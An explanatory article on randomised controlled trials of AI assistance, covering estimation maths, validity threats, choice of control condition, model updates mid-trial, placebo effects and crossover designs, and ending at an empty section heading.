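# Randomised controlled trials of AI assistance and model behaviour

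## What a randomised trial measures and why it needs no theory of the system

A randomised controlled trial (RCT) is an experiment that assigns people or other subjects by chance to a treatment or a comparison condition, then compares the two groups' outcomes. The statistician Ronald Fisher advocated the method for agricultural field trials in the 1920s, and Austin Bradford Hill brought it into medicine with a trial of the antibiotic streptomycin. Economists, psychologists and education researchers adopted it later. In recent years researchers have used it to study AI systems, especially large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A typical trial gives one group access to a model and the other only the internet or their usual tools, then sets both the same task, such as writing software, advising a customer or working through a laboratory procedure. The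 difference between the groups' performance estimates the model's uplift, which is the change in human performance caused by access to the model and can be positive, zero or negative.

Benchmarks, the usual way of testing a model, cannot measure the effect of AI assistance because they score the model working alone on a fixed set of questions or tasks. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiple-choice benchmarks often leave out the user, and that benchmarks by themselves are poor predictors of downstream outcomes, especially on economically or strategically important tasks. Red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, does involve people, but it often lacks the controlled comparison needed to estimate an effect.

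No theory lets us calculate how well a person will do with a model from the model's benchmark scores and the person's skills, in the way that a structural engineer can calculate what load a bridge will bear before it is built. Too much depends on what the person thinks to ask, which answers they believe and how long they spend checking them. A trial avoids this problem by measuring the result directly, and the mathematics behind it is short enough to give in full.

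### Two outcomes per person, one of them always missing

Each person in a trial has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the score they would get with AI, and Y(0) is the score they would get without it. The effect of AI on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). No one can observe this difference, because each person does the task under only one condition. The average treatment effect is the mean of these differences over everyone in the trial.

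Take six people:

| Person | Y(0), without AI | Gain | Y(1), with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 3 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 4 | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| 5 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 6 | 70 | 0 | 70 |

The gains add up to 40, so the average treatment effect is 40/6, or 6.67 points. An experimenter never sees this table, only one score per person. The obvious estimate is the mean score of the people with AI minus the mean score of the people without it, which is called the difference-in-means estimator.

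Whether the comparison works depends on who ends up in which group. Suppose the six people choose for themselves, and the three strongest (4, 5 and 6) choose AI. They average 66.67 with it, the other three average 46.67 without it, and AI appears to raise scores by 20 points. If the three weakest choose AI instead, they average 56.67 against 63.33 for the others, and AI appears to lower scores by almost 7 points. Recruiting ten thousand more volunteers who choose in the same way would not help, because the error comes from the choosing. Raudenbush (2018), in *On randomized experimentation in education*, gives a real example of this error. Some studies of school class size seemed to show that pupils learn more in large classes, almost surely because better teachers attract more students.

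Random assignment removes the error in four steps.

1. If chance picks three of the six for the AI group, each person has the same probability, one half, of being picked.
2. Go through every possible draw. Each person's Y(1) enters the AI group's mean in half of them, with a weight of one third each time. Averaged over all draws, the AI group's mean is therefore the mean of Y(1) over all six people, which is 370/6 = 61.67.
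3. By the same reasoning the control group's mean, averaged over all draws, is the mean of Y(0) over all six people: 330/6 = 55.
4. A difference between two means equals the mean of the differences. So the estimator averages 61.67 − 55 = 6.67, the true effect.

For N people in general, with E standing for the average over all possible draws:

E[mean of treated − mean of controls] = (1/N) Σ Yᵢ(1) − (1/N) Σ Yᵢ(0) = (1/N) Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)]

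An estimator with this property is unbiased. The four steps do not depend on how the model works, what makes someone good at the task, or whether AI helps everyone equally. Deaton and Cartwright, who critique the method's reputation in the social sciences in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, call the theorem remarkable for this reason. They also note that it is narrow. Step 4 holds for means but not for medians, percentiles or variances, so a trial cannot recover the median gain, for instance, without further assumptions.

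A randomised trial still depends on two conditions. First, one person's assignment must not change another person's score, as it would if people in the AI group passed tips to people in the control group. Second, after assignment, nothing except the treatment may cause the groups to diverge. Deaton and Cartwright stress that randomising at the start does not guarantee this, because people can drop out of one group more than the other, refuse their assignment, or try harder because they know which group they are in. Researchers therefore have to monitor the trial until the last score is recorded.

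### Right on average, possibly wrong this time

Experimenters run a trial only once, so their estimate can differ from the true effect. Suppose random assignment gives AI assistance to persons 1, 3 and 6, who score 50, 60 and 70, a mean of 60. The controls score 50, 60 and 60, a mean of 56.67. The estimated effect is the difference between the means, 3.33, which is half the true effect.

Deaton and Cartwright give a formula that accounts for the missing half. The difference in means equals the average effect among the treated plus the imbalance between the groups in everything else that affects the outcome. Here the three treated people gain 10, 10 and 0, an average of 6.67. Without AI, they would have averaged 53.33, against 56.67 for the controls. The imbalance is therefore −3.33, and the difference in means is 6.67 − 3.33 = 3.33. The experimenter cannot do this subtraction because they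 cannot observe what the treated people would have scored without AI.

There are 20 ways to pick three people from six, and the resulting estimates run from −6.67 to 20. Only two equal the true effect of 6.67. Three are negative, which makes AI seem harmful, and two are exactly zero. The mean over all 20 is 6.67, as the proof shows, but the typical distance from it (the standard deviation) is about 7 points, which is larger than the effect itself.

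Deaton and Cartwright find that even experts confuse being right on average with being right in a single trial. They quote an impact evaluation manual from the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, which says that randomisation eliminates all observed and unobserved factors that might explain a difference, so the estimate is the true impact. That is false for any single trial. In a later reply to their critics, *Reflections on Randomized Control Trials* (2018), they compare the unbiased estimator to an archer who misses two feet to the left half the time and two feet to the right the other half, so that the arrows are on target on average but none hits it.

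The comparison with an archer is a little unfair, because a trial also yields an estimate of how much its results would vary from draw to draw. Fisher's procedure shows how. If AI had no effect on anyone in the trial above, the six recorded scores would have been the same under any draw, so we can reassign them in all 20 possible ways and count how often the difference is 3.33 or more. This happens in 10 of the 20. Chance alone would produce a gap this large half the time, so a careful analyst would not report an effect on this evidence. In *Error point*, a statistician's defence of randomisation, Senn (2020) thinks that much criticism of the method overlooks this estimate of uncertainty. The more unobserved factors affect the outcome, the wider the stated uncertainty will be, but the result is still valid as long as it claims neither more nor less certainty than the data support. Deaton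 and Cartwright do not really disagree. They too value randomisation for the standard error (the estimate of how far results would vary from draw to draw), and deny only that randomisation makes any one estimate precise. The remaining dispute is over how often researchers get the standard error right. Larger trials also help, because the imbalance between groups tends to shrink as the groups grow.

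Even a very large trial measures the average effect, not the effect on each person. In the table, persons 5 and 6 gain nothing. Suppose another six people had the same scores without AI, but scored 70, 60, 60, 60, 70 and 50 with it, in that order. The six scores with AI are the same as before, just in a different order, so the average effect is still 6.67. But the weakest person has gained 30 points and the strongest has lost 20. Because a trial records each person's score either with AI or without it, never both, the results could not distinguish the two cases even with a million people of each kind. A firm that gives everyone the tool because "it adds seven points" may be making its best employee worse. Reporting separate averages for subgroups, such as beginners and experts, gives more detail but still doesn't show the effect on each person.

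### The price of needing no prior knowledge

An experimenter who already knows something about the outcome can get a more precise estimate than a plain draw gives. If an earlier test roughly predicts the six people's scores without AI, the experimenter can pair neighbours (1 with 2, 3 with 4, 5 with 6) and toss a coin within each pair. The eight possible assignments give estimates whose mean is still 6.67, but which range from −3.33 to 16.67, a narrower range than before. Fisher himself recommended this kind of blocking. His contemporary William Gosset, who worked for the Guinness brewery and had a financial stake in the answer, showed that well-chosen layouts with no randomness could give more precise estimates.

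Deaton and Cartwright defend randomisation partly because it can convince sceptics. If an experimenter assigns treatments by judgement, the results convince only people who share that judgement. A drug regulator or a hostile referee may not share it, and for them random assignment is worth the loss in precision because it doesn't depend on judgement. Much the same is true of AI testing, where the companies that build the models run or pay for some of the trials. An outsider has no particular reason to accept their view of which users or tasks are alike.

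Deaton and Cartwright think that ignoring prior knowledge harms science as a whole, because knowledge accumulates when new work builds on old. Their starkest example, taken from the philosopher John Worrall, is a machine that oxygenates the blood of newborns with a particular kind of lung failure. Its inventors understood the disease and had cut mortality from 80 to 20 per cent by directed trial and error, but they still felt obliged to run a randomised trial. The odds of assignment shifted towards whichever treatment was succeeding, and the one baby on conventional treatment died while all 11 on the machine lived. Not everyone was convinced, and in a further, standard trial, four of the ten control babies died and none of the nine on the machine did.

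The case is damning, but the theory in it was good. Ignoring theory loses less when the theory is poor. Deaton and Cartwright describe randomisation as what one does when one does not know enough to control the other causes, and concede that an RCT may be the best choice if the aim is an unbiased average, background knowledge is thin and the cost is acceptable. Raudenbush focuses instead on whether researchers introduce the change themselves. When a broad policy change creates comparable groups, such as children just old enough for a new pre-school scheme and children just too young for it, researchers can often manage without a lottery. When researchers introduce something new to see what it does, he thinks they should virtually always consider one, because any other way of forming the groups leaves them assuming that they have measured every relevant difference between people. Giving people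 a chatbot for an experiment is an intervention of that kind. Imbens (2018), a fellow economist replying in *Comments On*, adds that economists' attention to where their comparisons come from, including their use of randomised experiments, has greatly improved the credibility of empirical work since the mid-1980s.

The reply seems right for estimating the effects of AI assistance. Nobody has a theory of how people work with chatbots that compares with what those doctors knew about lungs. Researchers do know some things, such as that earlier scores predict later ones, and they can use this knowledge through blocking while still assigning participants at random.

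The critique matters more when somebody wants to apply the result elsewhere. Deaton and Cartwright argue that a rigorous estimate followed by a casual "and so it will work here too" is a weak argument, because an argument is only as strong as its weakest link. To apply an estimate to other people or another model, one needs to know what made the effect as large as it was. Trials of AI are so useful because they can be run without that knowledge, but they do not provide it either, which makes their results hard to generalise. Senn (2018), in *Being a statistician means never having to say you are certain*, rejects much of what Deaton and Cartwright write about estimation but likes their treatment of generalisation a good deal more.

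### Four ways for a conclusion to fail

Methodologists sort these problems under four kinds of validity, a scheme from the tradition of the psychologist Donald Campbell.

- Internal validity: whether the treatment caused the measured difference within the trial. It suffers if people in the control group quietly open a chatbot.
- Statistical conclusion validity: whether the data are sufficient, and properly analysed, for the claim. The six-person trial has none to speak of.
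- Construct validity: whether the treatment and the outcome measure stand for what the conclusion talks about. A written quiz on laboratory technique may be a bad stand-in for skill at the bench.
- External validity: whether the effect holds for other people, tasks, settings, models or dates.

The statistical results of published trials are less reliable than their reputation suggests. Deaton and Cartwright report that the economist Alwyn Young reanalysed 53 papers on randomised trials in leading economics journals, using Fisher's reshuffling method. For 30 to 40 per cent of the individual results that the papers reported as significant, Young could not rule out that the treatment had no effect on anyone.

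Failures of external validity can be expensive. Tennessee randomly assigned kindergarten pupils and teachers in 79 schools to large or small classes, and pupils in the small classes learned more reading and mathematics. California then spent about a billion dollars on smaller classes, and observers came to regard the effort as unsuccessful. Raudenbush explains that random assignment had given Tennessee's small and large classes teachers of similar average skill, whereas California had to find thousands of extra teachers quickly, many of them apparently unskilled. The Tennessee estimate was sound, but California's policy apparently lowered average teacher skill, which the trial had kept similar across class sizes.

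Paskov and colleagues studied how these problems look to people who run trials of AI. They approached 53 practitioners, interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025, and discussed 16 uplift studies with them. Nine of the studies were public, four were under review, and the teams did not expect to publish the other three, for commercial or security reasons. Six of the 16 dealt mainly with biology or biological risk, and seven looked in some way at whether a model could help an attacker do serious harm. All but one of the 16 were randomised trials with at least two groups.

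The sample sizes ran from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110 and only three studies above 1,000. If scores vary about as much as the unaided scores of the six people above, an evenly split trial of 110 people has a margin of error of roughly 4 points either way. It would probably detect an effect of 6.67 points but usually miss one of 2.

Paskov and colleagues identified nine methodological challenges from the transcripts. They recorded which kinds of validity each one threatens and graded how far it stems from the nature of language models. "Intensified" problems are familiar from other trials, and the standard remedies still largely work. "Transformed" problems have precedents, but those remedies fall short. "Native" problems have little or no precedent.

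| Challenge | Validity at risk | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks that cover only some of the relevant routes to an outcome | Construct | Intensified |
| Choosing a control condition when AI is already in everyday tools | Construct | Transformed |
| Recruiting the people the question is about | External | Intensified |
| Uneven and changing skill at using AI | Internal, external | Transformed |
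| Models that change during the trial | Construct, internal | Native |
| Tips spreading between groups, and controls using AI | Internal | Transformed |
| Participants' expectations of AI | Internal, external | Transformed |
| Incomplete reporting | External | Intensified |
| Reading results across models and over time | External | Intensified |

Only one of the nine problems is new to experimental science, which is that the manufacturer can change the treatment without notice halfway through a trial. Most of the rest are old problems in a worse form, which is mildly encouraging because medicine and economics have spent decades on them. Paskov and colleagues left out statistical conclusion validity because the practitioners did not complain about it. But the median sample was 110 participants, so it may still be a weak point.

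*RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has several limits. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees worked at institutions in the United States, and only one worked at an AI company. All drew on experience with models from 2025 or earlier, and the grades are the researchers' own judgement. The study was first released in March 2026 through RAND, an American policy research organisation whose working papers are not necessarily peer reviewed.

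### What chance can assign

Those interviews all concern one design, which randomly assigns who gets access to AI. It compares how well those people perform with how well others perform using whatever they would otherwise use.

A trial can also randomise how a model behaves towards people. Every participant talks to a model but is randomly assigned a version of it, such as one that flatters the user or one that disagrees when the user is mistaken. The outcome is what happens to the person, such as a changed opinion or a worse decision. Because both groups have a model, the comparison can isolate the effect of a single trait of its behaviour, but it cannot estimate the effect of having a model at all.

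In a third design, the model is the subject and the experimenter randomises the conditions it faces. For example, the experimenter might vary whether a prompt mentions that the conversation is a test, and record what the model does. The arithmetic of potential outcomes still applies, with prompts or conversations in place of people. The central difficulty, that a person can do a task for the first time only once, is smaller here. The experimenter can restart the model from the same prompt with one sentence changed as often as they like, provided nothing carries over from the earlier run. The model's answers usually vary from run to run, so the experimenter still compares averages. But every prompt can appear in both conditions, so the imbalance that halved the estimate in the six-person trial need not arise. Repeating the runs does not show whether the chosen prompts resemble the situations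 people care about, which is a question of construct and external validity.

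## Defining the treatment and the comparison group

In a trial of AI access, participants are randomly assigned to get the AI or not, but the researchers choose what "the AI" consists of and what the comparison group gets instead. A drug trial can describe its treatment with a chemical name and a dose. Access to a chatbot takes longer to describe, and two trials of it may have given people quite different things.

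### What comes with access

The measured uplift is the combined effect of the model and the conditions under which participants use it. Participants in the AI group use a particular version of a model through a particular interface, perhaps with tools such as web search or the ability to run code. The provider usually adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see) and safety filters that block some requests, and the researchers may add a tutorial. Participants also normally know that an AI is helping them, which might change how they work even if the help is worthless.

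Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, give an example of a misleading comparison. If the treatment group gets AI plus dedicated training and the control group gets neither, the gain could come from the AI, the training or the two together. Random assignment doesn't separate these explanations, because it only shows that the whole bundle caused the gain. The same problem arises if the treatment group gets the AI inside a well-designed new editor while the control group uses an old one. For that case they recommend a "placeholder" interface, which gives the control group the same layout with the AI features switched off.

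Sometimes it is right to test the whole bundle. A hospital that buys a diagnostic assistant also gets the interface and the training course, and it may only care about their combined effect. Researchers have to choose what to include, and the choice matters most for safety filters. A trial of whether a model helps novices with dangerous biology estimates the effect of the released product if the filters are on, whereas turning them off gives an estimate of how much the model could help novices who found a way round them, which is different and probably larger.

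In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmark tests. They want developers to state the exact model version, the safety measures active during testing, and how testers elicited the model's capabilities. They warn that testing only the safeguarded version can make a model look less dangerous than it will be once users defeat the safeguards. The standard doesn't cover trials with human participants, but readers of those trials need the same details. Without them, a finding of no uplift could mean that the model lacked useful knowledge or that it refused to answer.

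### Choosing the control condition

Suppose people average 65 points on some task when they use a new chatbot. These invented figures show how far the uplift depends on what the control group may use:

| Control group may use | Control mean | Uplift | What the trial estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 40 | +25 | The chatbot's effect on someone with no other help |
| Internet search without AI | 52 | +13 | What the chatbot adds to searching |
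| Older specialist software | 55 | +10 | The gain from replacing the current tool |
| An earlier model | 60 | +5 | The gain from upgrading |
| A human expert | 70 | −5 | Whether the chatbot can replace expert advice |

The model, the people and the task are the same in every row, yet someone could honestly report a gain of 25 points or a loss of 5, depending on which row they chose.

The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed described controls ranging from basic internet search to human experts. One of them pointed out that a control group always has some technology. Before programmers had Copilot, an AI coding assistant, they had autocompletion and other aids built into their editors, so a trial of Copilot measures what it adds to those. The interviewees wanted researchers to describe the tool or way of working that the AI replaces, and they suggested standard sets of control tools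 for common settings such as academic research.

A control group with no tools overstates the AI's practical benefit, because few people work without tools. An earlier model is a sensible control for a company deciding whether to release a new one, since the public already has the old one. But this control can hide a trend. If each of five successive models beats its predecessor by 5 points, no single trial shows an alarming gain, but the total gain is 25 points. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. Including the same reference point in every trial would reveal the trend.

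An internet-only control group no longer reliably goes without AI. Search engines now often put an AI-written answer above the links, so participants who follow the rules may still get help from a language model. Suppose half the control group see such answers and score 60 instead of 52. The control mean rises to 56, and the uplift falls from 13 to 9. The trial then estimates what an AI assistant adds to a search engine that already includes AI. Because the search company decides which queries get an AI answer, two trials with the same written protocol can have different control conditions.

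Researchers can block the AI answers in search results, but then they are comparing the chatbot with a kind of search that fewer and fewer people use. Which control is better depends on the decision the trial is meant to inform. A government that wants to know what a new model would add to the help already available should leave the AI answers on and record which participants saw them. To estimate what language models as a whole have contributed, researchers would have to block those answers.

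### Models that change during the trial

Intervention fidelity means that the treatment delivered is the one specified. A trial of AI assistance loses fidelity if the provider changes the model, the system prompt or the filters partway through. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues began planning an experiment when publicly available models could run code and install programming tools. Later the "same exact model" refused far more often, and the team could no longer get the earlier version.

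The damage done by changing an assistant during a trial depends on which participants the change reaches. Suppose the original version raises scores by 10 points and the updated version, which refuses more requests, raises them by 4. If everyone gets the update halfway through the trial and the researchers test people at a steady rate throughout, the estimate will be about 7 points. The comparison with the control group is still fair, but it measures the effect of having the service during those weeks rather than the effect of either version.

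An update that reaches some participants before others can bias comparisons between them. Suppose a trial gives everyone the chatbot but gives only one group a tutorial in using it. If a new version lowers scores by 6 points and the provider updates the tutorial group's accounts first, that group will score 6 points lower while the versions differ, even if the tutorial has no effect. Similarly, if heavy users get the new version first, a gap between experienced and inexperienced participants may reflect the version rather than their experience.

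To keep the model from changing during a trial, researchers can pin the version, which means using a dated copy that the provider promises not to alter. They can also log the configuration for every session, so that if the model does change, they can see when and analyse the two periods separately. The interviewees wanted providers to guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study and to offer secure access to older copies. A change is much more likely during a trial that runs for months than during a short laboratory task.

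Pinning the model version makes the treatment less realistic. Ordinary users get the updates, and the pinned version that a researcher reaches through an API may lack the tools, filters and system prompt of the ordinary app. The provider may also have withdrawn it by the time the results appear. The loss of realism seems worth accepting when researchers want to know what a particular model can do for people. But if they want to know what happens when a firm subscribes to a chatbot for a year, logging the updates makes more sense than preventing them, because the updates are part of what the firm is buying.

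### The model working alone

Researchers can add a third comparison with little extra work by giving the model the same tasks with no participant involved. If people with the model do no better than the control group, the result for the model alone helps to explain why. The model may be poor at the tasks, or it may do them well alone without improving the results of the people who use it.

Bean and colleagues (2026) found the second pattern in a trial of medical advice with 1,298 members of the public and ten scenarios. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024), since updated to include newer trials, summarises the result. Participants who used one of three language models were no better than the control group at choosing the appropriate action to take about the illness, and they were worse at identifying the relevant conditions, even though the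 models performed strongly on their own. Bean and colleagues attributed this gap to incomplete exchange of information between person and model, and to people's difficulty in using the model's suggestions. The participants' decisions were simulated, and people who are really ill might describe their symptoms with more care or with less.

Even experts using a model don't necessarily perform as well as the model alone. The same summary describes a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) in which 50 physicians worked through diagnostic problems. Access to a language model did not significantly improve their reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model again did well alone. In an online biology study, too, models alone often beat the novices they were assisting.

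Testing a model alone differs from testing it with users in who describes the problem and who makes the final decision. In a test of the model alone, a researcher typically supplies the whole case in an orderly form. In the trial, a participant has to decide which facts matter, type them in, and then decide whether to believe the answer. The model's score alone is therefore not a ceiling that users would reach just by using it properly. Researchers can separate the two differences by scoring the model's last answer in each participant's conversation. If that answer is right and the participant's decision is wrong, the participant failed to use good advice. If both are wrong, the error probably began with what the participant told the model.

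In Bean and colleagues' trial, medical chatbots' exam results did not carry over to the people using them, which is a problem for anyone choosing a chatbot by those results. For misuse, a low score among assisted novices is only partly reassuring, because it shows that these novices could not get the model's knowledge out of it, and people can learn to do that.

### Skill at using AI

One interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues to expect little uplift for a complete novice who has never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed at the same task after six months of learning. If 30 per cent of participants use AI well and gain 20 points while the rest gain nothing, the average effect is 6 points. If everyone later becomes proficient, the same model has an average effect of 20 points. The first figure describes the effect on the public today, but a company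 deciding whether a model is safe to release for several years may need an estimate closer to the second.

Training the participants moves the estimate closer to the effect for experienced users, though an hour's tutorial can't replace six months of practice. It also adds training to the treatment, so the researchers have to give the control group equal training in its own tools, such as an hour on searching the medical literature, to keep the comparison fair.

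Stratifying balances people's skill between the groups without changing it. It works like the pairing in the six-person example, but uses bands of AI skill instead of pairs of similar scores. Kelly and colleagues recommend this, with random draws in small blocks within each band when a trial has fewer than 500 people. Stratifying also lets researchers report the effect for each band separately. Showing that the effect differs between bands is much harder, because Kelly and colleagues estimate that it takes about four times the sample needed for the main effect. Most trials of around 110 people can't recruit that many.

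The easiest option is to measure participants' skill and use it in the analysis. Researchers must measure it before assignment, because people who use a chatbot during the trial will get better at it, and a later measure would include that improvement. Kelly and colleagues expect AI literacy and subject knowledge to have the strongest influence on how much a person gains from AI assistance. If they are right, trials should measure both. Training participants makes sense mainly when the research question is about trained users.

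### What participants believe

Patients often feel better after taking a pill with no active ingredient, so drug trials give the control group a dummy pill. Both groups then expect to improve, so any remaining difference comes from the drug. Software trials rarely include a comparable control. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) searched a large computing library and found 27 papers on placebo effects in technology use, only four of which compared a working system with a sham one.

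They then ran two experiments to isolate the effect of believing that an AI is helping. In the first, 369 people solved word puzzles online. The researchers told one group that an AI was reading their faces through the webcam and adjusting the difficulty, and told another that it was adjusting to their errors. The rest expected no help. There was no AI, and everyone faced the same difficulty. People who believed in the AI expected to do better, but their error rate did not differ significantly from the others'. In the second experiment, 100 people tried the puzzles both with and without the imaginary AI. They rated their performance higher with it, but again their errors did not change significantly. People with higher expectations did solve more puzzles, but this may only be because people who are good at word puzzles expect to do well.

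Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tried to reverse the effect. Participants had to say 400 times which of two letters had just flashed on a screen. Electrodes on their fingers supposedly fed an AI that adjusted the pace to their stress. The researchers told about half of them that the system improved performance, and the others that it worsened performance, raised stress and was unreliable. Everyone did the task once with the AI "active" and once with it "inactive". The negative description made little difference. Across both groups, people estimated their score at about 142 out of 200 with the AI on and 130 with it off, averaging their estimates from before and after the task.

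They also performed slightly better with the sham AI on, answering in 604 milliseconds instead of 611 and getting 90.1 per cent right instead of 89.4. This is weak evidence for Kloft and colleagues' conclusion that belief changes behaviour. Practice alone made people 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the experiment. If each of the 58 people in that analysis counts once, the published effect size implies that the 7-millisecond difference has a margin of error of about 15 milliseconds either way. Kloft and colleagues got a firmer result by analysing some 22,500 separate key presses and assuming that the sham affected everyone by the same amount. The effect was also no smaller in people who said afterwards that they hadn't believed in the AI, which is odd if belief was the cause.

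In an online follow-up with 90 people, Kloft and colleagues repeated the negative description and measured expectations but not performance. One group had to show that it understood the description before continuing. This group no longer expected more correct answers with the AI, but still expected to be faster and do better overall.

In a later experiment, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary office mouse. In one round, they were told that a machine-learning model was smoothing the cursor's path. In another, they rested a hand on a fake sensor that supposedly tuned the mouse to their heart rate and sweat. The students expected to do better in both rounds, as participants had in the earlier experiment, but their speed, accuracy, and ratings of workload and usability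 did not change significantly. However, a sample of 28 is large enough to detect only a medium-sized effect. Detecting a shift in speed as small as the one in Kloft and colleagues' experiment would require more than 500 people.

So a sham AI reliably raises people's expectations, but nobody has shown convincingly that it improves their performance. Clicking a target takes about a second, which leaves little time for belief to affect the result. In trials of real assistance, belief could still lower performance as well as raise it. Someone who spends two hours on a diagnosis with a chatbot they trust may check its answers less, or keep going when they would otherwise have given up. Kloft and colleagues cite earlier work by Villa and others in which people with high expectations of a sham system took greater risks.

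### A tutoring trial that hid the AI

Keeping participants unaware of which condition they are in (blinding) is usually impossible when the treatment is a conversation with a chatbot. Participants would soon recognise a dummy chatbot that gave useless answers. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the LearnLM Team at Google and the mathematics platform Eedi got around this by putting a human tutor between the model and the pupil.

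The trial ran for seven weeks in 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. Pupils received help when they got the first question of a unit wrong. Of the 165, 91 were randomly assigned to written hints and 74 to live tutoring by text chat. For those 74, the platform also randomised whether a human tutor wrote the messages in each session or LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, drafted them. A tutor approved, edited or replaced each LearnLM draft before the pupil saw it.

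| Share of pupils' attempts that succeeded | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with tutor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one correct answer in the unit after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the most interesting because it tests whether pupils could apply what they had learned to a new topic. LearnLM's advantage there was 10 points over a written hint but 5.5 over a human tutor, so the choice of control nearly halves the uplift within a single trial. The 95 per cent interval for the 5.5 points runs from −1.4 to 12.4. The LearnLM Team put the probability that LearnLM was better than the human tutor at 93.6 per cent, which is encouraging but leaves a 6.4 per cent chance that it was no better.

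The treatment was LearnLM supervised by tutors, all qualified teachers, who sent 74.4 per cent of its drafts unchanged and altered or replaced the rest. Their most common reason for changing a draft was pacing, because the model kept asking probing questions after pupils had lost patience. No group used LearnLM without a tutor, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if a school left pupils alone with the model. Google has since built LearnLM's teaching abilities into its Gemini models, and the LearnLM Team advises anyone repeating the work to use Gemini 2.5 Pro instead, which would mean testing a different treatment.

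The blinding removed most of the influence of pupils' expectations from the comparison, but none of the influence of tutors' expectations. The consent process told pupils that their tutors might use AI, but the screen looked the same in both kinds of session. Some pupils may still have guessed. One tutor thought that LearnLM's frequent emojis seemed fake and that the pupils noticed. The tutors always knew which kind of session they were in. One admitted to "being disappointed" when a session came without AI suggestions, and a disappointed tutor may teach less well.

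### Is expectation a confounder or part of real use?

Paskov and colleagues say researchers have to choose whether to treat participants' expectations as a confounder or as part of the effect. Expectations are a confounder if the aim is to measure what a model can do or to compare results from different studies, because an enthusiastic group could make a mediocre model look good. If the aim is to predict what will happen when a firm gives its staff a chatbot, any influence of expectations on their work is part of the effect, because the staff will know they have the chatbot.

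The second argument is right about the AI group but not about the controls. Controls in a trial often know that other people got an AI and they did not. They may resent this, or work harder to prove a point. Employees at a firm that has never considered buying a chatbot have no such reaction. A trial that treats expectation as part of real use should therefore still try to remove the controls' reaction, for instance by promising them access afterwards, which Kelly and colleagues recommend anyway for fairness. Enthusiasm may also fade as the tool becomes familiar, so a one-day trial could overstate what expectation contributes over a year.

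To compare models, researchers can give everyone an AI through the same interface and conceal which model it is. Participants in both groups should then have similar expectations, at least until the answers reveal which model they are using. In a comparison of AI with no AI, concealment can conflict with the rules on consent. Kloft and colleagues suggest telling participants as little as possible about the AI's involvement, while Kelly and colleagues say that participants must know about it, and that any deception needs an ethics board's approval and an explanation afterwards. In the tutoring trial, researchers compromised by telling everyone that an AI might be involved, but not when. This works when a human could plausibly have written the messages. For a coding assistant or a chatbot on a participant's own screen, researchers can do little more than ask participants beforehand what they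 expect, report that participants knew their condition, and conceal it from the people who grade the work.

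## Assigning people or tasks: the software developer trials

The unit of randomisation in a trial is whatever researchers assign by chance to treatment or control. Often it is a person, who then works with or without AI for the whole trial. It can also be a task, so that the same person has AI for some tasks and not for others. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates advanced AI models, has run two trials of software developers that randomised tasks. The first produced a surprising result. In the second, many participants no longer wanted to work without AI, a problem that other trials are likely to share.

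### Comparing people with themselves

When each person works under only one condition, differences in ability add noise to the comparison. In a crossover trial, each person works under both conditions in random order, and the researchers average each person's difference between the two. A person's ability affects their results in both conditions, so it cancels out.

Suppose the six people in the earlier example each do two equally hard tasks, one with AI and one without, and get the scores listed in the table. Their gains are 10, 10, 10, 10, 0 and 0, so the estimate equals the true effect of 6.67, whichever order they do the tasks in. When each person worked under only one condition, the estimate could range from −6.67 to 20.

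Real scores also vary from one occasion to the next, which a crossover does not remove. Let σ² be the variance of a single score and ρ the share of it that comes from lasting differences between people. If AI helps everyone about equally, the variance of the estimated effect is:

- 4σ²/M when M people work under one condition each, half with AI and half without
- 2σ²(1 − ρ)/N when N people work under both

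A crossover trial with N people is as precise as a trial that assigns each of M people to one condition when N = M(1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between people. If that share is three quarters, the crossover needs one eighth as many people, so 14 could give about the same precision as 110.

The weakness of a crossover is that the first session can affect the second. Ordinary practice does little harm if equal numbers of people start with and without AI, because the errors cancel. If everyone scores 6 points higher the second time, the apparent gain from AI is 6 points too big for people who get AI second and 6 points too small for people who get it first. An effect that carries over from only one condition does not cancel. Suppose people who start with AI learn a method from it that later adds 8 points to their unaided score. Three of the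 six unaided scores are then 8 points too high, and the estimated gain falls to (40 − 24)/6, or 2.67.

Drug researchers can leave a gap between the two periods for the first drug to leave the body, but people don't forget a good method after a short break. Researchers who suspect carry-over can discard the second session, but that leaves an ordinary trial with very few people. Researchers also need two different tasks of similar difficulty.

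Crossovers are most attractive when suitable participants are scarce. One biosecurity proposal is to use them to test professional biologists, on the grounds that people with some expertise will get dangerous help from a model before novices do. Biologists' experience can range from three years past a doctorate to 20 years and running a laboratory, and a small trial can't easily balance such differences between groups. In the proposed design, each expert would do one task with the internet alone and a matched task with a language model as well, with half using the model first. This would account for the differences between experts. But much of the help may come from knowledge the model provides, which experts who use it first would carry into the second task. Choosing two tasks that need different knowledge would reduce this carry-over but make the tasks harder to match.

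### A coin toss for every task

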